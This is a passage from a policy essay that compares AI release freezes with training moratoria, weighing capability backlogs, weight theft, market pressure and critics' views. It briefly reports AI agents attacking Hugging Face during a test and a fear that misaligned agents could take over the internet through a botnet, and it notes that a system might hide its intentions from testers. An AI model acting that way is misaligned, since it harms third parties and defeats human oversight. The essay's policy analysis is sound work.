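Four months may underestimate the lag, because Epoch can compare open models only with released ones, and internal models are further ahead. With a seven-month lag, open models would have matched 5.8 of the 14 points by the end of the year, and 8.2 would still be exclusive. The lead would also last longer if AI sped up the developer's research and nobody else's. If the developer's models improved by 28 points a year while open models kept gaining 14, the exclusive lead would be 18.7 points after a year, and the open models would be eight months behind.

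### Theft

Someone could also steal the weights of a withheld model, and the public might never find out. A foreign government would probably keep a stolen model for its own use, so the theft wouldn't give the public a more capable model, even though the developer would have lost its exclusive lead.

Developers take the risk of stolen weights seriously. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei considers that number representative of what AI is finding across the industry. The number doesn't measure how many of the issues would have helped a thief reach the weights. Alaga and Schuett think protecting a dangerous model during a pause might eventually require security good enough to keep out nation states.

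A freeze makes the new model harder to steal in one respect, because the developer doesn't need to copy its weights to all the machines that serve customers. But hundreds of researchers may still use the model every day. A longer freeze also gives thieves more reason to steal it, since it is further ahead of anything they could get legally.

### Pressure to release

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement of its November delays. This is weak evidence about how investors would react to a long freeze, because the training delay was only six weeks and the company kept selling its existing models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company's valuation had fallen from $2 trillion on its first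 day of trading to around $1.3 trillion, and that Amodei called the delays costly.

Competition is likely to matter more than one day's share price. Johnson reports that Amodei also suggested Anthropic wouldn't stand by while competitors passed it. Besides profit, Amodei has a safety reason for keeping up, because he argues that a leading company can do more to pull others towards safer practices. Both reasons get stronger as rivals catch up, so a company that freezes alone may end its freeze just when the ability it withheld is about to spread anyway.

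Political pressure could end a release freeze early, just as it could end a cap on training. In late 2026, though, American politics was moving partly toward restricting AI. Johnson describes a voter backlash against AI in the midterm elections and a new Democratic House majority whose leader had promised to make AI regulation a priority.

If pressure forces a freeze to end, the safeguards may not be ready. The developer might release its whole backlog with barely tested classifiers, and defenders would get no early access. A government can reduce this risk by requiring developers, from the start of the freeze, to prepare safeguards for each model as they finish it.

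### When nobody dares to lift the freeze

The prospect of a jump can also make a freeze permanent. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that if everyone can see that capability will leap when a training pause ends, governments may keep extending the pause or lift it only very slowly. One of his examples is Germany's halt to nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The halt was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to abandon nuclear power altogether.

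The argument also applies to release freezes, because the backlog grows every month. If defenders work at a fixed pace and have no early access, releasing a year's backlog at once causes four times the exposure of releasing six months' worth. An official who thinks the six-month backlog is too dangerous to release will have a much stronger reason to refuse after a year.

A freeze might never end if the law required developers to prove an AI system safe before any release. Barnett doubted that they could do this even in decades, because a system might hide its intentions from its testers. A test of specific safeguards, such as whether a classifier blocks known attacks, is easier to pass but gives less protection against unknown attacks.

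A government can make a permanent freeze less likely by writing the release schedule into the original rule. For example, the rule could allow companies to release their weakest stored model after six months and a better one every two months after that, unless officials find a specific danger. Officials would then have to justify each further delay. But they might let a dangerous model through because they ran out of time to examine it.

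A freeze on one company can't keep an ability from the public forever, because others will eventually match it. A worldwide freeze might do so, if governments could also stop people from publishing model weights. Barnett thought enforcing a long training ban could require a global police state, since training gets cheaper every year. A permanent release freeze would face a similar problem with small developers.

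## Release freezes and training moratoria compared

Barnett's worry that a halt could become permanent applies equally to training moratoria and release freezes. Other parts of the overhang argument change a good deal when we apply them to releases:

| | Training moratorium | Release freeze |
|---|---|---|
| What builds up | Chips and untried methods | Finished models |
| How certain the growth is | Uncertain, because companies may order fewer chips | Fairly certain while training continues |
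| Time needed to turn it into capability | Months or more, for training and testing | None inside the company, and perhaps days for customers |
| Who can inspect it beforehand | Nobody, because the new models don't exist yet | Staff, and any outsiders they invite |
| What changes when the halt ends | Progress at the frontier speeds up | The public gets better models |

The doubt about whether companies would keep buying chips applies much less to a release freeze. A developer that can still train wants as many chips as before, so even with less money to buy them, its own backlog would almost certainly grow. The worldwide backlog is harder to predict because it also depends on rivals outside the freeze.

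Nobody knows in advance how good a model a developer will train with stored chips, but its staff have already seen a finished model work.

The speed of a release matters most if lifting the halt turns out to be a mistake. When a training moratorium ends, a government probably has some months to change its mind before anyone finishes a much better model, whereas millions of people may be using a new model within days of a release freeze ending. The developer can usually withdraw the model, but that doesn't undo an attack someone has already carried out with it.

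On the other hand, a release freeze lets people examine a finished model before the public gets it. Experts disagree about how much this is worth. Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, expect model-by-model regulation to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might be. They fear companies would continue to act dangerously, but with official approval. If they are right, a year of tests during a freeze could leave a government more confident than it should be. Testers could still answer narrower questions, such as whether a known bypass works on the new model or which flaws it can find in a web browser.

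### One year without training, one year without releases

Suppose companies normally release every model as soon as they finish it, and a government then stops either training or releases for a year. We can measure the effect on customers by how many months the best model available to them lags behind the one they would have had without the halt.

For the training pause, the table uses Gan's model of catch-up growth, with research capacity doubling every year or every two years. For the release freeze, it assumes that research continues at normal speed and that companies release everything on the first day they can.

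| Time since the halt ended | Lag after a training pause, capacity doubling every year | Lag after a training pause, capacity doubling every two years | Lag after a release freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last day of the halt | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| First day afterwards | 12 months | 12 months | None |
| Six months | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | None |
| One year | 5.0 months | 8.0 months | None |
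| Two years | 2.3 months | 5.5 months | None |
| Three years | 1.1 months | 3.8 months | None |

Customers miss a year of progress in both cases. After the training pause, that year's progress reaches them over the next seven to nine months. In the faster case, they gain about 2.3 ECI points in the first month, twice the normal amount. After the release freeze, all 14 points arrive in one day.

Some lag would remain after a release freeze ended. If lost revenue slowed research to between 75 and 87 percent of its normal speed, customers would be about one and a half to three months behind on the first day after the freeze. Most of the year's progress would still arrive at once.

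The 14-point step is less alarming if the developer has used the year to test its new models. Suppose it finishes one every three months during the freeze. On the day the freeze ends, staff have had nine months to test the weakest of the four new models, six months for the next and three months for the one after that. The strongest, which most needs testing, has had the least because they have only just finished it. A government could let companies release only models that are at least three months old, though customers would at first get a model 3.5 points weaker.

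After a training pause, everybody has to learn about each new model from scratch. Developers have had an extra year with the old model, but they can't study it to find faults that appear only in more capable ones. They can still learn from each new model before building the next, unless they use all their stored computing power on the first training run and make an unusually large jump in capability.

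Under a training moratorium, the best model that company staff use in December is about as capable as the one they had in January, apart from any improvements the rules allow. Under a release freeze, it is 14 points better than in January, and any risk from internal use has grown with it.

### People who would slow releases

After Amodei published his September essay, Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, commented that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports the remark without giving his reasons. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests that companies gradually slow their releases. It says they have obvious reasons to dislike immediate hard stops, such as the six-month training pause that an open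 letter demanded in 2023.

These are mainly arguments about what is possible, but slowing releases also has some advantages. If most of the harm comes from strangers misusing public models, a release freeze keeps new abilities from them while it lasts. Society also keeps some of the benefits of research, because a company can publish a proof or a new drug design without publishing the model that helped find it. Companies can also restart releases quickly if a foreign competitor catches up, whereas a team that has stopped training needs time to prepare its next run.

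### People who think the main danger comes earlier

Many others think a model can do serious harm before anyone outside the company has used it. In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, the Brussels think tank CFG writes that the first wave of AI policy tried to make products safe before companies deployed them widely. CFG includes the EU's AI Act, the US executive order on AI and the UK AI Safety Institute's strategy in this wave, and wants regulation to start earlier. Policies that start at deployment have the same weakness as a release freeze if the danger comes from training or internal use.

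Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down, and both concern what happens before release. One was AI's growing role in building its successors. The other was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a test. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A ban on releasing new models would not have prevented the July attack, and it wouldn't prevent a worse one that started the same way.

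By "pacing", Fist and Khan mean slowing progress towards fully automated AI research. They hope that, with the right preparation, society could manage the risks of such research while AI's abilities improve faster and spread more widely than they do today. They count wide access among the things good policy should protect, so for them a release freeze would slow the wrong activity.

Some want to stop AI development altogether. The bill from Sanders and Casar would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until the United States has comprehensive federal rules, according to Common Dreams. Sanders compares the companies to drivers racing towards a cliff, who need to brake and not just ease off. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock-market debut. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement,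 which a company can pursue without releasing anything.

The events of 2026 support this view for accidents and loss of control, since the worst known incident happened during testing. They don't show how much harm misuse would cause. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their models' most dangerous hacking abilities from most customers, so we can't tell from the lack of a disaster what would have happened with wider access.

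### Whether Belrose's argument covers releases

Belrose opposed training pauses because she thought safety research depended on feedback. Researchers build a model, see what it does wrong and correct it. If each model is only modestly better than the last, they can also use the old one, which they understand well, to help align the new one. During a pause they would have only old models to study, and a jump afterwards would leave them little time to study the new ones. She thought almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps of this kind.

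A release freeze interrupts very little of this work inside the companies. Staff still get a slightly better model every few months and can use each one to study the next. No hardware sits idle because of a training ban, so lifting the freeze doesn't set off a burst of training. She most feared a jump in the abilities of the best existing AI, and a release freeze doesn't cause one.

Her argument does apply to people outside the developers. Academic safety researchers would have to keep testing their ideas on old models, so a release freeze would affect them much like a training pause. Developers would also stop learning how new models behave with the public. If the freeze ended abruptly, outside researchers and users would encounter a year's worth of new faults at once. A developer could avoid part of this by giving safety researchers restricted access to new models, which would break a strict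 freeze but would not release the models to the public.

She also doubted that lifting a training pause gradually would fully solve the problem, because developers would still get better hardware faster than they would have without a pause. Gradual releases have a similar drawback, since a company that releases a year's models in five months is moving more than twice as fast as usual. However, the later models have already existed for months, so the company can check whether a fault that users found in one is also present in the next, which it can't do with a model it has yet to train.

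Another of Belrose's objections is weaker against release freezes. She expected a pause in some countries to drive the least cautious researchers elsewhere. Under a release freeze, researchers can stay and keep working on the best models. Customers are more likely than researchers to leave, since they can switch to a foreign model without relocating.

### Where Amodei's proposals fit

Amodei shares Belrose's view that researchers learn most from capable models, but he draws a different conclusion. He thinks slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when studying alignment was like trying to understand human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but that current models are capable enough to be worth studying at length. He thinks the risk would fall greatly if companies gained even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and used that time for alignment research.

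Mathur's proposals include mandatory risk assessments, a waiting period between models, and compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed outside organisations. Regulators could then block training and internal use as well as commercial release.

Pacing is neither a release freeze nor a training moratorium. Amodei wrote in September that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In the November essay, he argues against stopping because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes that companies can build it safely.

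Under his plan, a backlog would still build up whenever regulators judged a model safe enough for staff but not for customers. If they blocked internal use as well, the model would stay in the backlog but couldn't be used to build a better one. The plan could therefore slow the growth of the gap by slowing the development of better models, which a rule about releases can't do.

Critics doubt it would slow progress enough. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety non-profit CivAI, thinks progress could still accelerate dramatically and that the proposed waits are too short. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts Anthropic will fight for them. According to Common Dreams, he says the only bill the company's lobbyists have promoted, a draft from October, would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models unless they posed imminent catastrophic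 harm. If Congress passed something like that draft, regulators could stop far fewer models than Amodei's essay suggests.

It is also unclear whether Amodei would support a complete halt if everyone joined it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks him to say plainly whether he would. If Amodei's only objection is that China would carry on, a verified international agreement should satisfy him. If he would still refuse because he wants the benefits and trusts the companies to build AI safely, the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is. thezvi suspects he would refuse, and also thinks the American lead over China is large enough to make the worry about China easier to manage than Amodei suggests.

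### Whether "overhang" is only an analogy

One could object that a backlog of finished models isn't an overhang. In the original argument, spare computing power speeds up AI progress once somebody can use it. Releasing a finished model doesn't improve the best AI, so "deployment overhang" may sound as alarming as the older idea without having the mechanism behind it.

The objection is right about takeoff. Even if lifting a training pause might cause a fast takeoff, it doesn't follow that lifting a release freeze would.

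But the comparison is sound for public access to AI. With both release freezes and training moratoria, a longer halt leads to a larger change when it ends, because more has accumulated in the meantime. The release freeze is the simpler case, because no one has to succeed at a difficult training run before the public gets the backlog.

A release can also speed up progress indirectly. After a year-long freeze, developers who are behind would suddenly have a much better model to distil, and might improve unusually fast for some months. For them, the released model acts rather like stored computing power. New sales would also help the leading company pay for more chips. Neither effect improves the best internal model on the day of the release. Access to the released model mainly helps other developers catch up with the leader, although stronger competition could later push the leader to go faster.

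### Whether a release freeze combines the worst of both

Another objection is that a release freeze is worse than either a training moratorium or no halt at all, because the public still faces a sudden jump in capabilities when the freeze ends, while companies keep developing more dangerous AI at full speed.

Critics are right that a release freeze, unlike a training moratorium, lets internal progress continue. If the main danger is that a company loses control of its best model, a moratorium that developers obey reduces that danger more than a release freeze does, though they may later make up some of the delay.

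The objection is weaker when a release freeze is compared with no halt at all. The companies would have made the same internal progress anyway, or slightly more, so we shouldn't count it against the freeze. The freeze does make the public step larger, and for a year outsiders see less of what the companies have. But it also keeps new abilities from the public for a while and gives defenders time to prepare. In the earlier example with a fixed rate of repair, closing half the gap beforehand was enough to make up for the larger step.

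A release freeze could still do more harm than good if nobody prepared for its end. It could also make stricter rules less likely, because voters who no longer see impressive new products may think AI has slowed down, and politicians can say they have already acted. But it might instead make stricter rules more likely, since employees' warnings about secret models attracted a good deal of attention in November. Nobody has tried a general freeze, so there is little evidence about which reaction would be stronger.

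### Stopping training and releases together

If a government stops both releases and training, the backlog of unreleased models stays roughly as it was on the first day, because companies can't add better models to it. Chips and methods still accumulate, as they would under a training moratorium, but probably more slowly, because companies lose the revenue from new models as well as the reason to train them.

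Suppose developers have a backlog of 3 ECI points when a one-year ban on both training and releases begins. If the government lifts both bans on the same day, the public gets 3 points at once, and then progress runs faster than normal while developers catch up. If the government had banned only training, companies could have released those 3 points during the halt. Adding a release freeze therefore creates a small jump that a training moratorium alone would avoid, but it also gives testers an extra year with the models that were already waiting.

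The order in which the bans end can matter more than the length of the freeze. If the government allows releases first, the public gets the 3-point backlog while training is still stopped, and defenders can adapt before anything stronger exists. If it instead allows training first and keeps releases frozen for another six months, AI systems improve at catch-up speed, using the computing power that built up during the training ban. On Gan's model, those six months bring 10 to 12 points of progress instead of the normal 7. With the original 3 points, the backlog reaches 13 to 15, about as much as a year-long release freeze would store.

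Anthropic's November pause on releases may outlast its delay to pretraining, which Scripps News puts at six weeks. Pretraining would then start while releases were still paused, but the jump when releases resume should be small unless the pause lasts until the model being trained is ready.

The scope of the training ban matters too. If it covers only pretraining, companies can keep improving their models with reinforcement learning, and the backlog would continue to grow. And if staff can use their best models for research, they can use them to search for better training methods all year. When training resumed, developers might have more new methods to apply than people assumed in the 2023 debate, when human researchers did nearly all of that work.

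Governments could also slow both releases and training without stopping either. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (felipecalerof, June 2026) argues that pauses don't give society the most time at the capability levels where it needs time most. The essay proposes adjustable limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, and a deployment tax based on a model's capability. Regulators could tighten the research limits as models approached a dangerous level and relax them gradually afterward, so developers would not get all their stored computing power back at once.

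A deployment tax would also leave a smaller backlog than a freeze, because companies could still sell their newest models at a higher price. When the tax ended, use might jump as prices fell, but most customers would already have had access. The tax would do little against skilled criminals, who need few chips and could afford to pay it.
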